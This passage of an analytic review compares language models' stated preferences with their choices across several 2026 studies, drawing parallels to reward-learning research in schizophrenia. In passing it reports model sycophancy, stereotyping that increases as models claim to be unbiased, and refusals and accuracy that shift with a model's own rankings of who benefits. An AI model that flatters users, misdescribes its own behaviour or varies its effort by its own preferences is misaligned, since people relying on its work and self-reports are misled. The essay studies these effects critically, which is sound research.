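An example without deferral shows how stated and revealed preferences can conflict. Suppose a model's decisions imply that a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of illness is $p$, the model should diagnose illness when $4p > 1-p$, or when $p$ is above 0.20. If the model states that a missed illness is ten times as bad, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 0.09. For a patient with a probability of 0.15, the ratio implied by the model's decisions gives an expected loss of 0.60 for answering "well" and 0.85 for answering "ill", so the model should answer "well". The stated ratio raises the expected loss of "well" to 1.50 and leaves "ill" at 0.85, so the model should answer "ill". The two ratios lead to different diagnoses only between the two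 thresholds, so patients with a probability of 0.05 or 0.70 would not reveal the mismatch.

Yamin and colleagues scored each set of costs by how often the model had chosen the lowest-cost option. Fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model, while the costs that models stated for a condition in general matched 24% to 58%. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. Asking about a particular patient made little consistent difference. It raised Llama's score from 55% to 60% but lowered DeepSeek's from 41% to 32%.

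At first sight, this is what the carry-over view predicts. The choices follow a rule, and the model gives the wrong rule when asked.

### Problems with the comparison

Yamin and colleagues describe no separate test set, so they seem to have scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they used to fit them. With only three numbers to adjust, the fit can't have memorised the decisions, and the scores are probably not inflated by much. The fitted costs still had an advantage over the costs the model gave, because a computer chose them to suit the decisions, while the model had to give its costs without seeing those decisions.

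Fitted costs should nearly always match more of a model's decisions than its general self-report does, but in three of the 16 combinations of model and condition they matched fewer. This can happen because the fit maximises the probability of the decisions, not the number of exact matches. The three exceptions also mean that in some cases the fitted costs did not describe the choices very well.

Deferral is a bigger problem. If a missed illness costs 4, a false alarm 1 and deferring 0.4, a model should defer whenever the probability of illness is between 0.10 and 0.60. If deferring costs only 0.02, it should defer between 0.005 and 0.98, which covers almost every patient. Yamin and colleagues report that models nearly always deferred in some conditions, and that the fitted cost of deferring was then close to zero. In such a condition, using the fitted costs to predict the model's choices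 can give a very high score because the prediction is "defer" every time, but someone who knew nothing about the patients or the costs could score equally well by always predicting "defer".

The stated costs can fail just as completely. Suppose the model's stated costs are 10 for a missed illness and 1 each for a false alarm and a deferral. One of the two diagnoses then always has a lower expected cost than deferring, so these costs never predict a deferral. If the model defers every time, its self-report scores zero.

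This may be what happened with GPT-5 at minimal effort on diabetes, where the fitted costs matched 98.6% of decisions and the stated costs matched none. The published results don't give the rate of deferral for each condition, so this explanation is an inference. The table shows that diabetes affects the averages a great deal.

| Model | Stated costs, all conditions | Fitted costs, all conditions | Stated costs, without diabetes | Fitted costs, without diabetes |
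|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24% | 82% | 32% | 77% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58% | 75% | 64% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 44% | 66% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 59% | 57% |

Without diabetes, the gap is still large for GPT-5 at minimal effort and for DeepSeek. It falls to nine percentage points for GPT-5 at high effort, and for Llama the stated costs do slightly better than the fitted ones.

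The researchers told the model that it was helping to design a diagnostic system and asked what the relative costs "should be", which is not quite asking the model to describe itself. A doctor could sincerely answer that a missed illness should count ten times as much as a false alarm, and still act as though it counted four times as much. The researchers also defined deferral in this question as sending the patient for further tests, but in the decision prompt they only asked whether the model could decide.

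A further result seems to count against a fixed, slowly learned trade-off, but some models may simply have copied an example in the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own earlier probability to the decision prompt, the models became more decisive, and the fitted cost of deferring rose. A number the model had produced itself should not have changed how it weighed the errors. However, the example reply, which was there to show the format, had also changed. It showed a model that could not decide in the basic prompt, and one that could decide in the prompts with a probability.

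Noise in the stated probabilities probably doesn't explain any of these results. When the researchers randomly altered those probabilities by about 10%, the fitted ratios for the basic prompt changed by no more than 2.5%. But the choices were not revealed preferences in the strict sense, since there was no patient and nothing happened to the model if it was wrong.

### A partial test of a shared cause

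If patients and models share a cause, a model that makes better use of its prompt should show a smaller gap. Comparing GPT-5 at high and minimal effort gives a rough test. Yamin and colleagues put a set of costs into the prompt, asked for decisions and fitted the costs again to see how well models could use the values they were given. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the ones supplied. At high effort, GPT-5's ratios came close to the target more often than any other model's, and moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. At minimal effort, they moved the wrong way in 25%, and often fell short when they moved the right way.

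The gap between stated and fitted costs was also much smaller at high reasoning effort (17 percentage points) than at minimal effort (58), as the shared-cause view predicts. But this compares two settings of one model, and reasoning effort changed the choices as well as the self-reports. The pattern does not hold across models. Llama had the smallest gap of all, mainly because the fitted costs described its choices so poorly.

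### Stated probabilities

Each decision depends on the probability of illness as well as the costs, and models' stated probabilities might also leave out something that affects their choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using the same four models and conditions.

The model might state a 0.30 probability of illness for every patient in a group but diagnose illness in only some of them. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about these patients, the ones it diagnoses should be no more likely to be ill than the rest. If they are ill more often, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities lack.

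The decisions contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and condition. To measure how much, the researchers trained a separate statistical model to predict who was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama. For DeepSeek and both settings of GPT-5, the average reduction was only 5% or 6%, and for two of these three the true average could be zero. For GPT-5 at minimal effort on diabetes, adding the decision did not improve the prediction, as expected if the model almost always deferred.

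This is perhaps the closest match to the idea of a model that has learned more than it can report, but noise in the stated probabilities could also explain the result. When the researchers repeated the question about the same patient, the models gave somewhat different probabilities, with a typical spread of about 0.10. A decision could therefore add information by acting as a second rough reading of the same underlying estimate, just as reading an imprecise thermometer twice gives a better estimate of the temperature. To rule this out, researchers could average many stated probabilities for each patient and see whether the decision still adds information.

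The stated probabilities were also informative. In nine of the 16 combinations, the model's choices shifted clearly and steadily towards diagnosing illness as its stated probability rose. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly broke this pattern. So even where the decisions add information, the stated probabilities still seem to contain most of the information available.

### Stated reasons

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) studies how models explain their choices, and avoids scoring a fit on the same data used to produce it. Models chose between two imaginary drugs, policies or pieces of software and named the attribute that mattered most. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B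 and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

From each model's answers to 400 problems, the researchers estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is how many steps better option A is than option B on attribute $f$, $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute, and $\beta_0$ allows for a general tendency to choose A or B.

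Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.0, safety 0.7 and durability 0.3, with no general leaning toward either drug. Drug A is one step better on efficacy, while drug B is two steps better on safety and one on durability. The total is 1.0 − 1.4 − 0.3, or −0.7, which gives drug A about a one in three chance of being chosen. The model will probably choose drug B, mainly because of safety. If it chooses B but says durability mattered most, its stated reason doesn't match the fitted one.

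The researchers then used the weights to predict choices on 100 new problems and got 80% right, so the pattern in the choices extended beyond the problems used for the fit. The attribute the model named matched the fitted one only 61% of the time.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and less often with four attributes. Many of the mismatches were near-ties. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes contributed almost equally, the named attribute differed from the fitted one 42% of the time. In the quarter with the clearest leader, it differed only 11% of the time, so self-reports are a fairly good guide when there is a clear answer.

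The evidence for the carry-over view comes from an experiment by Freedman and Toni on 314 cases in which the named and fitted attributes differed. They deleted each attribute in turn and asked again. Deleting the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the named one. Setting an attribute to "medium" for both options gave similar results (60% and 31%). Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because across all the models, two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time when the researchers varied the layout or simply repeated the question. In these cases, the fitted attribute was a better guide to what drove the choice than the one the model named.

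This is the strongest support for the view among these studies, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the choice change. But it concerns reasons, not preferences. A model could choose drug B, truthfully say that it prefers drug B, and still be wrong about why. People with no disorder of reward learning may do the same.

### Trust in algorithms and experts

The most obvious clash between models' stated and revealed preferences comes from a study of trust. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested eight models in mid-2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the experts higher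 on average, by between 5 and 31 points.

The researchers then had the models bet an imaginary $100 on either a human expert or an algorithm. Each prompt listed ten past predictions from both, along with the outcomes. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so an ideal bettor would have backed the human half the time. The models backed the algorithm more often, including about 70% of the time when the predictions were about student performance or repeat offending. The median model was 2.6 times as likely to favour the human when it rated trust as when it placed a bet.

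The betting task has little in common with implicit learning, even though a model that praises human experts and bets against them seems to fit the carry-over view very well. All the evidence was in the prompt, and the model had to work out from it which predictor was more accurate, which is closer to the explicit task with the pictures. Many of the 2024 models did this badly. When the human had the better record, the smaller models wrongly bet on the algorithm about two-thirds of the time. These errors were in the models' bets, and the study doesn't show that their ratings were a worse guide to anything than the bets were.

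Bo and colleagues repeated both tasks in January 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The newer models were much better at betting on the stronger predictor. Their average ratings of experts and algorithms were close to equal, but each model rated the algorithm higher on more than half of its comparisons. All six favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets, the reverse of the gap about 18 months earlier, though the evidence was weaker for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout.

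The carry-over view is consistent with the reversal. The researchers suggest that training text may have become more favourable to algorithms as public attitudes changed. If self-reports depend on that text, the ratings would change too. But the view would have been equally consistent with a gap in the original direction. Defenders of the view would need to measure attitudes in the training text before looking at the next model's ratings to predict which way those ratings will lean.

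## The case that models' stated preferences do track their choices

The same weights produce a model's choices and its answers about what it prefers, so it would not be surprising if the two usually agreed. Most of the mismatches found by Yamin and colleagues and by Freedman and Toni are compatible with the claim that stated preferences track choices, because neither group compared a plain statement of preference with a choice made in a separate conversation.

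Several studies from 2026 do something closer to this. They mostly find that models' stated preferences agree with the choices they make and the advice they give, but agree little or not at all with how well they do a job.

### Advice about donations

The highest correlations come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models from two companies. They don't name the models, which they label A to E, or the 72 possible recipients of donations, which the published prompts call "entities".

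The researchers first showed each model every possible pair of entities, 2,556 in all, five times each. The model had to name the one with the most positive impact on the world. They turned the answers into Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess:

$$\text{score} = 1500 + 32\,(\text{wins} - \text{expected wins})$$

All entities start with the same score, so each is expected to win half of its 71 comparisons, or 35.5. An entity that wins 50 scores 1,964, and one that wins 20 scores 1,004. Used this way, the formula ranks entities by how many comparisons they won.

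Each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single list. For all five models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models could also alphabetize the entities almost perfectly, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so the rankings did not come from an arbitrary habit of listing entities in a particular order.

In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. The correlations between the models' advice and their earlier rankings ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

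These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two questions are nearly the same. The "preference" question was about which entity did more good, not which one the model liked, and someone wondering where to donate is asking much the same thing. The $100,000 prompt even included a statement that more money should go to the more useful entities. A model with settled opinions about charities and no preferences of its own would produce the same results. The advice also had no consequences for the model, so it was not a revealed preference in the strict sense.

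Still, the result counts a little against the carry-over view. An opinion a model stated in one conversation reappeared in its practical advice in another.

The refusals are harder to explain as models answering the same question twice. To get usable answers, Slama and colleagues had told some models how to begin their replies and had written the opening words for others. When they stopped doing this, the models often declined to give donation advice, and a program repeated each question until it got an answer, up to 100 times. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they had ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

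The size of the effect varied widely between models. For each standard deviation increase in an entity's score, Model A needed about a third of an attempt fewer before it answered, while Model D needed 15 to 20 fewer. Model D also reached the limit of 100 attempts on 37% of questions. The pattern held for the other four models when the researchers dropped the questions on which the limit was reached.

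The models' stated reasons for refusing also varied with the ranking. When Models C, D and E refused to advise on the entities they ranked highest, 96% to 99% of their refusals described the decision as personal. For the lowest-ranked entities, only 51% to 61% did, and refusals more often cited a need to stay neutral.

The models' rankings correlated with their refusals even though nobody had asked them to act on the rankings, so what they said was linked to what they did. But the rankings may not have influenced the refusals. If some of the entities were controversial, a model could have ranked them low and avoided discussing them for that reason. The study measured only correlations, so it can't separate these explanations.

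### Rating a task and then choosing it

A more direct test is to ask a model how much it wants to do a task and then see whether it picks that task. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models that were already old when it was published. Each model rated its motivation to do 1,305 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. Repeating the test gave much the same ranking of tasks (an average correlation of 0.88).

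In other sessions, with no record of its ratings, each model was shown two tasks and told to choose one and do it. Each model saw all 1,500 pairs twice. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other. When it switched, its ratings of the two tasks did not differ significantly.

An average gap doesn't show how well the ratings predict a single choice. For that, the researchers fitted a curve:

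$$P(\text{choose task 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

Here $d$ is how many points higher the model rated task 1, and $\beta$ measures how strongly its choices follow its ratings. This form leaves out any general leaning towards one of the tasks. For GPT-4o, $\beta$ was 0.111, so the model had about a 75% chance of choosing a task it rated 10 points higher than the other. The third column of the table gives the corresponding probability for the other models.

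| Model | Average lead of the chosen task | Chance of choosing a task rated 10 points higher | Pairs in which the chosen task had the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0 points | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 8.2 points | 78% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.9 points | 60% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 11.1 points | 58% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 points | 55% | 60% |

Equal ratings would lower the figures in the last column, which probably explains why GPT-4o Mini has the lowest figure there even though its choices follow its ratings most closely. For the two small open models, a 10-point lead in ratings predicts the choice barely better than chance.

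Nahum and colleagues' prompt told the model to do the task it picked, but they cut off the reply as soon as the model had named its choice. Because the model never did the work, the experiment does not quite meet the strict test of revealed preference, although the model chose under the same prompt it would have seen if it had been allowed to continue.

The range of tasks is a bigger concern. The tasks included counting to a billion, physical jobs no chatbot can do, and requests a model ought to refuse. Task type accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings. Some of the agreement must come from models giving low ratings to impossible jobs and then avoiding them. The agreement would be more convincing if the ratings predicted choices between two ordinary tasks of the same type, such as two summaries.

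The researchers also changed the ratings deliberately by adding a sentence before a task, and the models' choices mostly changed with them. An offer of $1,000 raised the ratings, and the models chose the task with the offer 81% of the time. A warning that the task was too hard and there was no point in trying lowered the ratings, and the models chose that task only 12.5% of the time. A threat of punishment had a less consistent effect. It raised ratings overall, but GPT-4o chose the task with the threat only 43% of the time.

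This may explain why models' stated preferences matched their choices here but not in the medical experiments. A model rating a task only has to evaluate the thing it will later choose or reject, but to say how many times worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, it has to put a number on a rule it applies across hundreds of decisions. Similarly, a person might reliably pick the better of two flats but struggle to say how much rent an extra room is worth to them.

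### Broad traits and specific intentions

Some earlier, much-cited evidence for a gap comes from personality tests. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-control. The models ranged from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

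The same models then did four tasks from psychology. In a card game, they decided how many cards to turn over, knowing that some carried a penalty. They paired words with social groups, which can show stereotyping. They answered factual questions and rated their confidence twice, as a measure of honesty. And they judged moral dilemmas, first alone and then after a user had disagreed with them, to test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to give in to the user.

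In people, each trait has a known or expected link with behaviour. For instance, people with more self-control tend to take fewer risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviours were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, about the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was the only model clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also told the models to adopt an agreeable personality. The models' agreeableness scores rose sharply, but they gave in to users about as often as before.

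This apparently clean dissociation between self-report and behaviour came from a harsh test. Even in people, broad traits predict particular acts poorly, with correlations that seldom exceed 0.20. Someone who is generally cautious can still be reckless at cards. The study also expected models' traits and behaviour to be related in the same direction as in humans, which is a strange standard. If a model reliably became less sycophantic as its agreeableness score rose, its self-report would predict its behaviour very well, but the study would count this as a failure.

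Some of the same researchers later revised the conclusion. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task, but asked about the behaviour itself. For example, a question might ask whether the model intended to turn cards over carefully in this game, rather than whether it was a cautious person. In people, intentions of this kind correlate at about 0.47 with what they go on to do.

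The researchers ran each model about 54 times per task, varying the system prompt, the randomness of its replies and the attitude described in the questions. They then checked whether the model showed more of the behaviour in runs where its self-reports were higher. The questions and the task were in the same conversation in some runs and in separate conversations in others.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and the other |
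|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Without the stereotyping task, the average correlation for a single conversation was 0.40, close to the human figure. The Big Five questionnaire predicted almost nothing even under these favourable conditions. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour, three were significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected. So the choice of questionnaire explains a good part of the earlier failure.

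In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clear positive link between their stated preferences and their choices. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports steadier but did not restore the link for any of the other nine.

The last column of the table helps to explain the results for sycophancy. When the questions were in the prompt, models tended to adopt the attitude they had just been asked about, without being told to, and they behaved differently when the questions were absent. The agreement between stated preferences and behaviour within one conversation therefore arose mostly because the questionnaire influenced the behaviour. A user who asked a model about sycophancy would learn nothing about how it would treat someone else in a separate conversation.

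The self-reports were fairly stable from one setting to the other (a correlation of 0.59), but the behaviour was not, so this failure of prediction is not the one the carry-over view implies.

The stereotyping task does fit the carry-over view. The models' behaviour hardly changed between settings, so training had probably determined it. But the more strongly a model said that it intended to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. However, a negative correlation is worse than no correlation for anyone who wants to rely on a model's self-reports.

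Kocielnik and colleagues' results are also compatible with the better ones from Nahum and colleagues, because the two studies test whether self-reports track different things. Nahum and colleagues compared a model's ratings of over a thousand tasks, some delightful and some absurd. Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of one model on one task, which differed only in wording and settings. A model could easily tell an appealing task from a tedious one and still fail to predict small shifts in its behaviour from run to run.

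### Preferences offered as incentives

People also show what they want by working for it. If a model's stated preferences are anything like human desires, it should do better work when something it prefers depends on the result.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first gave each model thousands of forced choices between outcomes. Most of the outcomes were lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a certain country or religion, and the rest were political policies. From the answers they fitted a score, or *utility*, for every outcome:

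$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $u$ is an outcome's utility, $\sigma$ is how much the model's valuation of it varies, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If both values of $\sigma$ are 1, the model picks the outcome with higher utility 64% of the time when the difference in utility is 0.5, and 92% of the time when it is 2.

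The researchers held out 5% of the pairs and used the utilities to predict the models' choices on them. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model and type of outcome. Some predictions were easy, such as that a model would rather save 1,000 people than one. But the policies involve no such numbers, and the utilities still predicted 92% of the choices between them.

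None of these outcomes would really happen, so the choices were stated preferences in the strict sense. They were also very orderly ones.

Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models, which did not see the sponsor's offer, compared the work from the two versions in both orders and could declare a tie.

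The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is no better than chance. There was no clear effect for any of the seven models on any of the four tasks. By contrast, other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
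| Preferred outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Instruction to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The third row shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could tell when they did. The last row shows that a sentence about the outcome could change the work, so the models were not ignoring the sponsor or treating the competition as make-believe. However, the harmful outcomes made the work worse, and developers had probably trained the models to avoid such outcomes. The experiment does not show any outcome making the work better.

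Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. Essay quality didn't rise steadily with the utility gap either, although the 10% of comparisons with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57%.

The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, and more than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. An advantage of a few percentage points is therefore still possible, but not one close to the effect of telling the model to try harder.

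Slama and colleagues found effects about that small. In the last part of their study, a user asked for help with a reading-comprehension question and promised to donate the prize to one of the 72 entities. Two of the five models answered slightly more accurately when the money would go to an entity they had ranked higher. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.64. They could be this high despite tiny differences in accuracy because each entity's accuracy was averaged over thousands of questions. For Model C, which had the higher correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its favourites. Model D tended to be less accurate for entities it had ranked higher, and the other two models showed no clear pattern.

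Refusals on these questions were just as mixed. Model C refused more often when the prize would go to an entity it had ranked low, and Model D refused more often when it would go to a favourite. Slama and colleagues also tried longer tasks that required web searches or breaking into a practice computer system, and found no effect of preference. With only ten entities per model, though, they could have missed a small effect.

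### Why effort is harder to predict than another choice

The 94% accuracy comes from predicting more answers to the same kind of question. A set of 150 outcomes forms 11,175 pairs, but each outcome has only one place in a model's ranking, so a few thousand answers are enough to work out most of the others. If the model picks pandas over cobras and cobras over cockroaches, it will almost certainly pick pandas over cockroaches. Accurate predictions show that the answers fit a single ranking, but not that the ranking affects anything else the model does. Any quirk of the answer format would also affect both the original choices and the predicted ones.

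A forced choice also makes weak preferences look strong. If nothing else separates two outcomes, even a slight preference can decide the choice every time. Someone may choose tea over coffee every morning for years and still not walk an extra street to get it. An essay's quality depends on the topic, the instructions and a good deal of chance, so a preference that decides every forced choice could still have too small an effect on essay quality to notice.

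Training probably weakens the influence of preferences further. Developers reward models for doing good work no matter who benefits, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this pressure may outweigh whatever preferences a model has. A professional translator may similarly do good work for a client they dislike.

The two tests also give the model different information. It sees both outcomes when it chooses, but only one when it writes an essay, with no reminder in the prompt that the money might have gone to something better or worse.

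Nahum and colleagues found that a judging model's scores for effort correlated at 0.31 with the motivation that models reported before a task, and at 0.44 with the motivation they reported afterwards. But these figures compare different tasks. A model that gives a low rating to counting to a billion may be correctly predicting a poor result, and after the task its rating can reflect how badly it did. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the consequences, which is the better test of whether a preference makes a model work harder.

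Nahum and colleagues added sentences to the tasks, and the results fit this explanation. Models reliably put in less effort when told there was no point in trying, while offers of money and words of encouragement had mixed effects. The discouraging sentence is close to an instruction to try less, and models follow instructions about effort.

A model that says it prefers pandas, picks pandas and then works no harder for them has still described its choices accurately, so none of this is the gap that the carry-over view predicts. The closest match in the psychiatric studies, if there is one, is the patients' loss of motivation, which was not consistently linked to poor explicit learning.

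## The case that the gap comes from the measurements

The link between loss of motivation and poor explicit learning appeared in the consortium's first sample of patients but not in its second, possibly because the tasks give noisy scores. Noise could also explain why patients look impaired on one task and normal on the other. They may have trouble with both kinds of learning, but only one task is good enough to detect it. Similarly, flaws in the questions could explain why language models seem to state one preference and choose another. The models may describe their preferences fairly well, or have no settled preferences to describe.

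### How repeatable the patients' scores are

Pratt and colleagues gave people both tasks twice, about a month apart, and measured two kinds of reliability. *Internal consistency* is how closely the parts of a test agree within a single sitting. It averaged 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement, so people with a strong bias in one block of the face task tended to have one in the other blocks too. *Test–retest reliability* is how consistently a test ranks people across two sittings. It averaged only 0.33, so about a third of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between people.

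A score can be consistent within a session but change by the next one. Suppose someone wins several times early on by answering "long". They may then favour "long" for the rest of the session, so all three blocks will agree. If early luck favours the other answer a month later, their preference may switch too. Pratt and colleagues suspect that chance in the feedback caused some of the noise, and suggest using many more trials or more predictable rewards. Participants also saw different faces and pictures the second time, which may have lowered the agreement between sessions.

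Retest reliability was low for response bias and somewhat better for accuracy in the training phase of the explicit task. Scores from the transfer phase were the least reliable, and parts of that phase agreed poorly even within a session. This phase contains the pairing that researchers use to distinguish a problem with prediction errors from a problem with representing value, so it is not surprising that results on that pairing have failed to replicate.

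Low reliability also limits how strongly two tests can correlate. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their reliabilities, the correlation to expect is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

When both reliabilities are 0.33, the square root is also 0.33. Two tasks that measured exactly the same ability would therefore correlate at about 0.33, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.1. (The same limit applies to anyone trying to predict noisy behaviour, including a model trying to predict its own.)

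Barch and colleagues found no correlation between the implicit and explicit tasks in 203 people. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, so they would almost certainly have detected a correlation of 0.33 but would usually have missed one of 0.1. Unless the scores were much noisier than those in the later sample, their result is decent evidence against a single ability behind both tasks, though it is poor evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

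The results for working memory are hard to interpret for the same reason. Among patients, working memory correlated with accuracy on the explicit task (0.26 for gains and 0.29 for losses) but hardly at all with bias towards reward on the implicit task. This difference suggests two separate processes, but it could also arise if the implicit score is noisier, because noise weakens a score's correlations with everything else. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* describes a similar problem. Scores on a test of attention and control seemed more closely related to memory in people with schizophrenia than in the comparison group, but the test was less reliable in the comparison group, which could have produced the difference by itself.

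### Discriminating power

*Windows to the soul*, a review of vision research on schizophrenia, points out that people with the disorder do worse than controls on practically every task. A researcher who gives patients two tasks should therefore expect a deficit on both, but may detect it only on the one that better separates strong performers from weak ones. In the 1970s the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman warned that researchers were mistaking such results for a deficit in one particular ability. They called a test's capacity to separate people its *discriminating power*. This depends partly on the test's reliability and difficulty, since a test can't separate people if nearly everyone gets full marks or has to guess.

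If patients' true ability is $d$ standard deviations below controls', a test with reliability $R$ will on average show a deficit of $d\sqrt{R}$. The table assumes a true deficit of 0.5 and 56 people in each group, about the size of Barch and colleagues' control and schizophrenia groups.

| Reliability of the test | Deficit that appears | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
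| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A researcher who used the tests in the top and bottom rows would report a deficit in one ability and normal performance in the other, although the patients were equally impaired in both. The difference between 0.45 and 0.22 could easily arise by chance, so the researcher could not conclude that the patients did worse on one test than on the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller deficit, the researcher would need more than 300 people in each group.

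Barch and colleagues concede that they did not match their tasks for discriminating power. They suggest that the implicit task may be less demanding because reward only has to bias a choice.

This criticism casts doubt on whether the patients' implicit learning is normal, because random noise can hide a deficit. But noise is unlikely to produce the same deficit in two large samples, so their poor explicit learning is probably real.

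A hidden deficit should still pull the patients' average below the controls', and in Lewandowski and colleagues' study it was slightly below. But Pratt and colleagues' patients with schizoaffective disorder had a larger bias than controls in the version with losses, and from the first session to the second, bias towards reward grew more in people with schizophrenia than in controls. The face task has also detected a reduced bias in depressed people, so it can detect at least some deficits. The dissociation could well be real, but comparing these two tasks can't establish it.

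*Windows to the soul* recommends testing people across a range of difficulty and plotting their answers as a curve, which might improve the face task. Researchers could vary the length of the mouth in small steps and record how often a participant answers "long" at each length. Learning from reward should shift the whole curve sideways, while poor eyesight or inattention should flatten it.

### Letting models answer "it depends"

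A language model's answers can change with the format of a question. *Mind the Gap* tested how much the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on whether a model has to choose.

The study covered 24 models and 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and justice. To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked each model which of two values should take priority, for every pair and in five wordings. For what they called revealed preferences, they had each model choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, such as one in which it was an AI monitoring a clinical trial. Another model had already listed the values behind each action. The values behind the chosen action "won" and those behind the other action "lost".

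This gave two rankings of the 16 values. If $d$ is the number of places a value moves between them, their rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{16\,(16^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{680}$$

When two rankings are unrelated, their correlation is about 0, and a typical value's position differs by 6.5 places between them. The difference falls to 5.8 places at a correlation of 0.2 and to 3.6 places at 0.7.

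The researchers then let models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. They left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Stated preferences | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings | Its relation to capability (16 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models | −0.20, not significant |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher | 0.58 |
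| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04, not significant |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7, even though the model's choices in the dilemmas had not changed. The relation to capability in the second row is less secure than it looks, because an ordinary correlation on the same data was 0.42 and not significant.

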